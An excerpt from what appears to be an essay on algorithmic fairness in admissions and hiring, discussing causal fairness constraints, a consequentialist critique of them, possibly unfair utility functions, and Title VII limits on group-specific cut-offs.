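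Nilforoshan and colleagues favour a consequentialist approach, in which decision-makers state how much they value each outcome, including diversity, and then look for the policy with the best expected results. They still pose a strong challenge to supporters of FIO, who have to explain whom a constraint benefits if it leaves the target group with fewer places and the college with fewer graduates.

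One possible answer is that the measure of success may itself be unfair. If students from one group graduate less often because the college treats them worse, ranking applicants by their chance of graduating disadvantages that group in admissions too. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) examines whether the utility function is fair. But it also argues that causal constraints often favour intuitively unfair policies in cases where the protected attribute has no causal effect on the decision.

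The law may also rule out the policies that dominate causally fair ones. These policies generally need a different cut-off for each group, and Title VII forbids American employers to use different cut-offs for men and women on employment-related tests. It also forbids adjusting the results of such tests by sex, which could obstruct FIO's own corrections if a court treated the firm's screening score as a test.
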